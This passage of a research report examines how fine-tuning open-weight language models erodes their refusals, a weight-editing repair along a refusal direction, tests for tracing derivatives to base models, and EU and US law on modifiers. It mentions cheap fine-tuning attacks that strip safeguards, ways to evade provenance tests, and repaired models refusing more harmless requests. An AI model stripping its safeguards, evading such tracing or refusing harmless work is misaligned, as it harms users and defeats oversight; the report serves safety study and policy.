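| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

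The eight small Llama derivatives lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but those eight include the version of Llama from before post-training, which scored 17.5 points below the base. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The Qwen3-1.7B derivatives lost nothing on average, though one scored 13.5 points below its base and another 18.5 points above. Their more consistent problem was that they refused many more harmless requests.

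The model cards were a poor guide to these results. A Llama derivative trained partly on content-safety data lost 14.2 points, while one whose card didn't mention safety gained 6.2, so someone choosing between them by their cards would probably have picked the less safe one.

The researchers hand-picked the models from the better-documented ones, so the averages don't estimate the safety of derivatives in general. These averages may also understate the losses, because every test began with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. A Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal worked badly or the tests missed much of its effect.

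The repair uses a direction v that the researchers find by comparing the base model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. They then change selected matrices in the derivative:

W_new = W + λv(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of each matrix's output that lies along v. With λ at 0.2, the value used for the small models, a component of 5 becomes 6 and the rest of the output stays the same. Finding the directions for a small base model takes a minute or two on one chip, and the resulting adapter can be loaded onto any derivative of that base without training.

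The repair raised the average safety score in all four families. In three of them, the derivatives' average ended more than three points above their base model's score. The repair also made the models, especially the largest, refuse more harmless requests, and three of the eight small Llama derivatives got worse overall. The researchers found the directions using prompts from the same 15 sets as the test prompts, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar requests. They recommend measuring each model before and after the repair.

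Measuring it is difficult, though. Han and Takahashi used three language models as graders and took the majority verdict, but all three agreed on only 22 percent of the answers. For the small models, using only one grader could make the repair appear to reduce safety rather than improve it. If specialists have this much trouble grading, a clinic shouldn't have to choose a grader by itself.

### What the developer must hand over

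Modifiers usually have enough computing power to run a refusal test, so they can do much of the checking if the developer gives them a suitable test and a way to interpret the result.

The developer should therefore provide its test prompts, sorted by subject, with about 300 for each subject in which it wants to show a failure rate below 1 percent. It should also name the grader, publish the grader's false positive and false negative rates, and state which temperature and standing instructions to use. Otherwise, a difference between the clinic's result and the developer's might come from differences in the test rather than from the training.

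Published prompts could end up in someone's training data, and the model might learn to refuse only those. The developer could keep a second set unpublished and send each modifier a fresh selection from it. The clinic would return only the model's answers for grading, so its weights and notes could stay on site, but it would first have to check that the answers didn't repeat anything from a patient's record.

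The developer also needs to supply a pass mark for each subject, along with the base model's results. To set the marks, it should fine-tune the model several times with different seeds and report how much the results vary. A pass mark based on a single run could be too high and fail many acceptable versions, or too low and let bad ones through. The contract sketched for the clinic depends on the developer doing this work.

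A developer should list known weak points when it supplies the test. If its trials showed that training on medical notes weakened refusals about drugs, or that problems appeared only in answers written as notes, the clinic could test those cases more heavily. The developer could also supply a repair such as Han and Takahashi's, along with its measured side effects. When it finds a new weakness, it should publish prompts that reveal it so that modifiers can check their own versions.

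The clinic would still have to write its own questions about children's care, run the tests and judge the doubtful answers. Reading all 3,000 answers at 30 seconds each would take its staff 25 hours. A clinic could manage that once a year, but not after every weekly update. It would have to retrain less often, or rely on a grader accurate enough that staff needed to read only a small sample.

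## Can a modified model be traced to its base?

When a weakness is discovered in a base model, the clinic can check its own version for it only if it hears about the weakness and knows that its version comes from that base. The clinic also needs to know exactly which model it started from to tell whether a conditional claim applies, because such a claim covers only the base named in it. Both checks depend on the model's lineage, the record of which models it was made from and how.

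### American companies and Chinese base models

In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were already in wide use and that much of the use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which people could find, although removing it took a $5 billion programme.

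Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing. If Alibaba found a fault in Qwen, it would therefore have no contract or invoice identifying Airbnb as a user to warn.

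The committees are mainly worried about dependence on China, but a developer in any country would have the same trouble finding its model's derivatives. The committees overstate how much each product keeps of the original model's behaviour, since fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses. A company that knows which model its version came from knows which faults to test for, and can then check whether its version still has them.

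*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The US administration was also considering requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). A company could obey such a ban or disclosure rule only if it knew which models its products contained, including any that suppliers had renamed.

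### Lineage that makers declare

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name its base in a field of the model card. The site uses these fields to build a model tree, which lists the adapters, fine-tunes, merges and quantized versions of each base. The uploader of a merged model can name several bases.

The uploader fills in the field, so it may be blank or wrong. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) warn in *TokenPrint* that model cards may omit the base, and the mismatched Llama adapter that Aharon and colleagues found shows that a stated base can be wrong. Private derivatives, such as the clinic's, don't appear in the tree. It is hard to say how complete these records are because the missing derivatives are hard to count.

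Errors in naming a model's base also accumulate. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. If each of four successive makers had a 90 percent chance of naming its base correctly, all four would be right only 66 percent of the time.

Signed files can make the record more reliable. A short code, called a hash, can be calculated from any file, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a downloaded copy is the one the developer signed. The signature still matches if the clinic keeps its adapter in a separate file, but not if the clinic merges the adapter into the weights.

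The clinic could extend the chain by signing its own statement, which would list the hashes of its adapter and base and the date of its last refusal test. The signature would show who made the statement and that nobody had altered it since, but the statement could still be false.

An AI bill of materials lists the components of a product, such as its models, adapters, datasets and filters. A company like DoorDash could search these lists for a faulty base model instead of asking every engineering team whether it uses one. But if a supplier sold a renamed Qwen model as its own, customers would copy the wrong name into their lists, and someone would have to examine the model itself to find the error.

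### Comparing a model's answers

An investigator can test a suspected derivative without seeing its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually continues a text much as its base would. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose random short pieces of text that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
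2. Give each text to the suspect and to the possible base, and calculate μ, the share of texts for which both produce the same next token.
3. Compare the suspect in the same way with several control models, which are similar in purpose but known not to be its ancestors. This gives a rate μᵢ for each control.
4. Check whether μ is higher than every μᵢ by more than chance would explain.

The last step uses a standard statistical test. With T texts, and p as the average of the two rates:

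z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible base on 43 percent of texts and with the closest control on 40 percent. With 1,000 texts, z is 1.36, and a gap that large would appear by luck about 9 percent of the time, which is too often to conclude anything. With 3,000 texts, z is 2.36 and the chance falls to about 1 percent. Nikolić and colleagues adjust for the number of controls so that the total chance of a false match due to sampling luck is at most 5 percent.

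Researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 texts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were real (precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives (recall). When the investigators had a particular base in mind, precision was close to 100 percent.

Using more texts improved recall but reduced precision, because the test picked up weaker resemblances between unrelated models. The 5 percent limit doesn't cover these errors. Two medical models that different companies trained on similar documents may really give similar answers, and using more texts won't remove that resemblance.

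The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 percent in one collection of models and below 10 percent in another, which included more specialised models. Anyone testing the clinic's version should include other medical models among the controls.

### Comparing weights

An investigator who has both models' files can get much stronger evidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the order of the hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements in each layer. The random weights at the start of training determine which unit ends up doing which job. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order.

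The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model comes from the other, each unit should usually pair with the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is random. With ten units, all ten would match by chance only once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have far more units, so even imperfect agreement is convincing.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the 7-billion-weight Llama design. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. It found no relationship between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

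This version of the test fails if someone reorders the units after training, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that compares two sets of values within each layer. Reordering the units should move both sets together, so the new test can still identify the model. It also worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller, pruned Llama 3.2-3B. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were close to what a valid test would give.

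Tests that compare weights can't identify a teacher model if only its outputs were used to train the new model. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two share no starting weights. But a model can pick up bad behaviour from a teacher's outputs, so a lineage record should name the teacher as well as the base.

### TokenPrint and Stemma

Two methods from 2026 are designed to get more information from a model's predictions. TokenPrint gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and records the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. To compare two models, it divides the number of tokens their lists share by the number of different tokens across both lists. If two lists of 20 share ten tokens, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Wu and colleagues mostly read these predictions from just before the model's final layers, which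 requires access to its internals. But a version that used only the top five tokens of the final output worked nearly as well.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) trace models by their wrong answers instead. They look for multiple-choice questions on which the base model picks the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and an unrelated model rarely does. A derivative tends to inherit these mistakes. The name comes from stemmatics, in which scholars use shared copying errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. On 40 such questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base on 39, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched that base on 10.

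Stemma's main experiment covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. It found 87.8 percent of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions, but Zhang and colleagues pooled the results, so Stemma could be weak on one type without it showing in the overall figure. The table shows what the studies found for each type.

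| Kind of derivative | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | TokenPrint: overlaps of 0.76 and 0.81 between two Qwen models and their instruction-tuned versions, against an average of 0.22 for unrelated models. Weight test: all 69 related pairs found |
| Quantized | TokenPrint: overlap with the original of 0.92 at 8 bits per weight and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits |
| Distilled, starting from an existing base | TokenPrint: true base among the top two of 33 candidates for all five models, but first for only one |
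| Merged | Stemma: seven merged models, counted only in the pooled 87.8 percent |
| Pruned | Weight test: matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to those of Llama 3.1-8B |

TokenPrint's results for distilled models show how hard it is to find the exact parent. For two of the five, it ranked the instruction-tuned version of the base above the base itself. That would be good enough for deciding whom to warn about a fault in the whole family, but not for the clinic's contract, because a model and its instruction-tuned version can refuse at very different rates.

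Models trained on the same data can also appear to share weights. Three Pythia models of different sizes, trained on identical data but sharing no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48, while three distilled models and their true bases averaged only 0.39. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for narrowing down the candidates and don't treat a high score as proof.

Detection also depends on how people access a model. Many services wrap each request in a chat format, which changes the text the model receives. With the chat format, the match rate that Nikolić and colleagues use identified only 19 percent of related pairs in Stemma's collection, at the same limit on false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues removed the format from every model, it identified 82 percent. They left out the comparison with controls, so they did not retest the full method, but their result suggests that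 the original results may not carry over to chatbots. Stemma's own figure was 90 percent without the chat format, almost the same as with it.

### Searching a large collection

A test that works well on one suspected derivative can produce mostly false matches in a large search. Suppose a developer wants to warn the owners of 500 derivatives among 100,000 models. Its test finds 85 percent of real derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models. The search would then produce about 425 correct matches and 995 false ones.

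- Real derivatives flagged: 0.85 × 500 = 425
- Unrelated models flagged: 0.01 × 99,500 = 995
- Share of matches that are real: 425 / 1,420, or about 30 percent

Nikolić and colleagues reported much higher precision partly because derivatives were common in their collections, making up 383 of the 531 models in the larger one. The same test is also far more convincing when the developer already has good reason to suspect a particular model. If the developer thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model came from its base, a match would raise the probability to about 99 percent.

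The test could wrongly flag only about one unrelated model in 2,100 if 90 percent of the matches in the large search are to be real. Current experiments are too small to show such a low rate. Stemma's had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1 percent limit allowed up to six false alarms. Researchers would need to test about 6,300 unrelated pairs without a false alarm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in 2,100. Those pairs would also have to resemble the models in the search.

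Whether 30 percent is good enough depends on what the developer does with the matches. If it only sends a warning, 995 owners might run an unnecessary test, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of reaching 425 who need it. Using the same list to accuse companies of breaking a licence or a ban on Chinese models would be indefensible. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should base enforcement on Stemma's score alone.

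Where the weights are public, the developer could check all 1,420 matches with a weight test and discard most of the false ones. This wouldn't recover the 75 derivatives that the first test missed. It also wouldn't help with a product like Airbnb's assistant unless the company cooperated, because the weights are on the company's own servers.

These figures for tests of a model's answers all assume that nobody tried to hide the model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Stemma's questions come mainly from a public set, so someone could train a model to answer them differently. These tests are therefore better at finding a derivative whose maker forgot to name the base than one whose maker is hiding it.

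### What hosting sites do with lineage

Hosting sites already have a lot of this information, because many makers openly describe their changes. In November 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting over 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Anyone can find these models by searching for the tag, without needing a fingerprint. The site has to decide whether to leave them up, restrict who can download them or take them down.

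The decision matters more as base models improve. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. The committee says that stripping the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A site that knew which base a stripped model came from could treat derivatives of Zhipu's model more strictly than those of a small, weak model.

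Removing every tagged model would also hinder research. Stemma's collection, for example, includes a small Qwen model whose maker had removed its refusals. If a tag led automatically to removal, makers would stop using it, and the site would lose its easiest way of finding these models. It would then have to test uploads itself. Because it holds the files, it could use weight tests to compare each upload with a short list of the most dangerous bases. It would also have to test how the model behaved to find out whether the safeguards were still there.

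Sites could also use lineage to pass on warnings. If a developer reported a fault in a base model, the site could put a notice on the page of every derivative in its tree and message each maker. The clinic's private version wouldn't be in the tree, so the clinic would have to subscribe to notices about its base. A developer could offer that subscription when someone downloads the model. For people who want to hear about problems, like the clinic's staff, a subscription would be more reliable than any fingerprint.

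## Whom does the law hold responsible for a modified model?

Tracing a model to its base shows who made it, but not who has a legal duty to check it. In the European Union, whether a modifier takes on the duties for general-purpose models depends largely on how much computation they used, and almost no modifier uses enough. American state laws on advanced AI place duties on the largest developers. Liability law covers more people, but it mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

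### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Lawmakers recognised in the Act that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but they didn't specify when the person who fine-tunes a model becomes the new model's provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

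Suppose the original has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the figures are:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One-third line: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Ten million tokens is 20,000 clinical notes of 500 tokens each. Training on them takes two-thirds of a millionth of the original computation, or two millionths of the threshold. To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train this model on 5 trillion tokens.

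A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The 70-billion-weight model falls in the second group, so a modifier who couldn't estimate its training computation would face a threshold 63 times lower than one who could. Developers can prevent this by publishing the figure.

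Some companies could exceed the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that post-training accounted for 40 percent of the computation behind OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds as much as all the earlier training, so a company that did the same work on someone else's model would be well above the threshold.

The European Commission has kept the criterion so far. Its help desk for the AI Act gives the same threshold and fallbacks, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" and open to change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes guidelines issued in 2026 and mentions no change to the rule on modifiers.

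### What a modifier owes above the line

A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, and none requires a safety test.

Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. If a company retrained the 70-billion-weight model with 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total, including the original training, would be 8.5 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The company could therefore become the provider of a new model and have no duty under these rules to find out whether that model refuses dangerous requests.

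A modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. On a question-and-answer page, the Commission omits this case and describes a modifier's duties as limited to documenting the change.

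*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

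### Does computation track the loss of safety?

The Commission set the threshold high so that most people who fine-tune models would have no provider duties. It based the threshold on computation because developers can estimate it fairly easily, though it conceded that computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It made the threshold a fraction of the computation used to train the original model because training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would have treated the two unequally.

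The Commission also expects a modification above the line to change the model substantially. That is plausible, but a modification below the line can do so too. The 1,000-step attack priced earlier at about $3.30 used around 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations on a model with 8 billion weights. If the developer had trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, the line would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and the attack would use about seven millionths of that.

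A lower limit wouldn't solve this problem. The Seoul hospital's training run used about as many operations as the attack, so any limit low enough to cover the attacker would also cover many hospitals. The amount of computation also doesn't explain why some benign training runs do more damage than others. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the same 100 examples did far more damage when the researchers trained all the weights than when they trained an adapter.

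The criterion works reasonably well for deciding who should write new documentation, because a very large training run usually adds a lot of data and ability. But it is almost no help in identifying who has weakened a model's refusals.

### Who answers for smaller changes?

Sources differ on how strictly to read the one-third threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) similarly describes a case-by-case assessment in which a change above a third is generally presumed significant. But the Commission writes on its question-and-answer page that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third.

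Someone who spends $100 removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk could significantly change that risk. That person would then be a provider on CMS's reading, but not on the stricter one. The guidelines fit CMS's reading better, since the Commission calls the compute threshold indicative and says that each case needs its own assessment.

It is also unclear how far the original provider's duties extend. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that a modifier and the original provider may both have to comply, while Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that the division is not always clear. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible for systemic risk partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This suggests that the original provider should foresee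 the effects of smaller ones, which fits the Code of Practice's requirement to test safeguards against fine-tuning. But a duty to test likely attacks before release is much narrower than responsibility for every derivative.

Hacker and Holweg describe the gap this can leave. Suppose an organisation uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk and offers the result as a chatbot. If only the original developer counts as a provider, the organisation has no duty to assess or reduce the new risks. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

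They would keep the one-third threshold but add what they call consequence scanning, a structured look at who the change might harm and how. A modifier below the threshold would become a provider if the scan revealed a major risk. Under this test, fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be exempt, while changing the weights to remove refusals would make the modifier a provider, however little computation it took. They developed the test in response to the Commission's 2025 consultation draft, but the final guidelines kept the feature the test was meant to correct.

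This would deal with deliberate removal better than accidental damage, because a scan of the clinic's notes would probably find nothing dangerous. Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and analysing the differences, which would be more useful to the clinic than the scan.

The answer may differ for hosted fine-tuning. The Commission says in a footnote that who controls the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If OpenAI trains a customer's version of its own model and keeps the weights, OpenAI could therefore count as the modifier. It would then still be the provider of the customer's version, because the Commission treats later versions that a provider makes from the same large pre-training run as the same model. This supports the view that whoever has control should be responsible, but the Commission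 leaves the question to be decided case by case.

### Separate rules for AI systems

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, which are models combined with parts such as an interface. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants and some medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

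Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose, regardless of how much computation the change used.

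*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a report for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. The retailer later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos. Together, those changes would probably be substantial. Routine retraining on the past year's applications, which might slightly shift the results for different groups, is harder to classify. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the report, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

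A company can also become a provider without changing a model's weights. For example, using a general-purpose chatbot to filter CVs changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one. A clinic that fine-tuned a model only to draft notes might stay outside the high-risk rules, but a clinic that used an unmodified model to recommend treatment might fall under them if the software then counted as a medical device needing outside assessment.

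Under the rule on planned changes, a provider can describe in advance which updates it expects and show that the system will remain compliant after them. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment leaves less work for whoever modifies the system later. But a general-purpose system that wasn't high-risk has no such assessment to use as a baseline.

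Even a well-planned update to one system can make another work less well. In another of Schnurr's examples, an update makes a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the software's scores to decide when to alert ward staff. Although nobody has modified this second system, its alerts may get worse because the scores now mean something slightly different.

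When a new company takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being responsible for that system but must supply necessary information and reasonable technical help. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission has not finished its guidance on substantial modification. According to Mayer Brown, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

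### Liability when a modified model causes injury

An injured person may be able to claim compensation even if no one broke the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to put it into national law.

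A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the victim can't show that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer.

The Directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from the relevant product safety rules. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant law for AI, so a new provider under the Act should also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. If courts used the one-third line from the Commission's guidelines to identify new manufacturers, hardly any modifier would be liable as one. But the Commission states that the guidelines don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

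Where the safety rules set no threshold, the Directive has its own test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A small fine-tuning run could meet this test. So the clinic might have no duty under the AI Act to test its version, yet still be liable as a manufacturer if that version injured a child.

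A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defense works well for a company that adds winglets to an aircraft with a faulty engine, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, because training on one subject can change how the model handles others.

Hacker and Holweg propose testing the original model for the same fault. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier would be responsible. If the original also produces it at a statistically significant rate, the original provider would be responsible too. Suppose the clinic's version omits a serious warning from 30 of 1,000 test notes and the base model omits it from 3. Most of the fault seems to come from the clinic's training, but the base model has it too. The law can make both parties jointly liable when both contributed.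 To make this comparison possible, the clinic should keep a copy of the exact base model it started from.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Claims about discrimination or defamation fall under national law. Hacker and Holweg point out that victims usually have to prove fault under national law, except in discrimination cases, where liability is strict. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts the weights for free.

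### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. At 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the 70-billion-weight model would be at about a sixteenth of the threshold, so neither its developer nor a clinic that fine-tuned it would have duties under the law.

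Ordinary modifiers of larger models are probably not covered either, because the definition of a frontier developer requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The result is less certain for a company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to someone else's model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The new model's total is above 10²⁶, but the company supplied less than a fifth of it.

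SB 53 covers a frontier developer's own modifications. The developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need new disclosures. California thus leaves much of that decision to the company.

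Other states have followed with laws aimed at the same few companies. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue figure to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An earlier version, passed by the legislature in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). It would be useful for auditors to ask whether a developer has tested its model against fine-tuning, but the audit requirement would not cover a small modifier.

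California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a much clearer rule on derivatives. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

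For a model just above the threshold, SB 1047's line was close to the EU's one-third. Unlike the EU's rules, the bill would have made the original developer responsible for changes below that line, including cheap attacks on the model's safeguards. This gave developers of open-weight models reason to fear it. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

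Developers may still face claims under ordinary American liability law. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision that held that failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. An injured person could argue that a developer should have expected people to fine-tune away its model's refusals. The developer could reply that nobody yet knows how to prevent this in an open-weight model. The court would then have to consider whether publishing the weights was itself unreasonable.

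Congress has not settled who is responsible for a modified model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could stop the release of a dangerous base model, but most modifications would happen after the approval.

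The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its effect on derivatives would depend on whom the final text treated as the developer. If that meant only the company that trained the base model, the company could have to pay for faults a modifier introduced. If it meant anyone who changed the weights, a small clinic could face the same liability as a large AI company. Congress could avoid both results with an explicit rule on derivatives, like the one in SB 1047.
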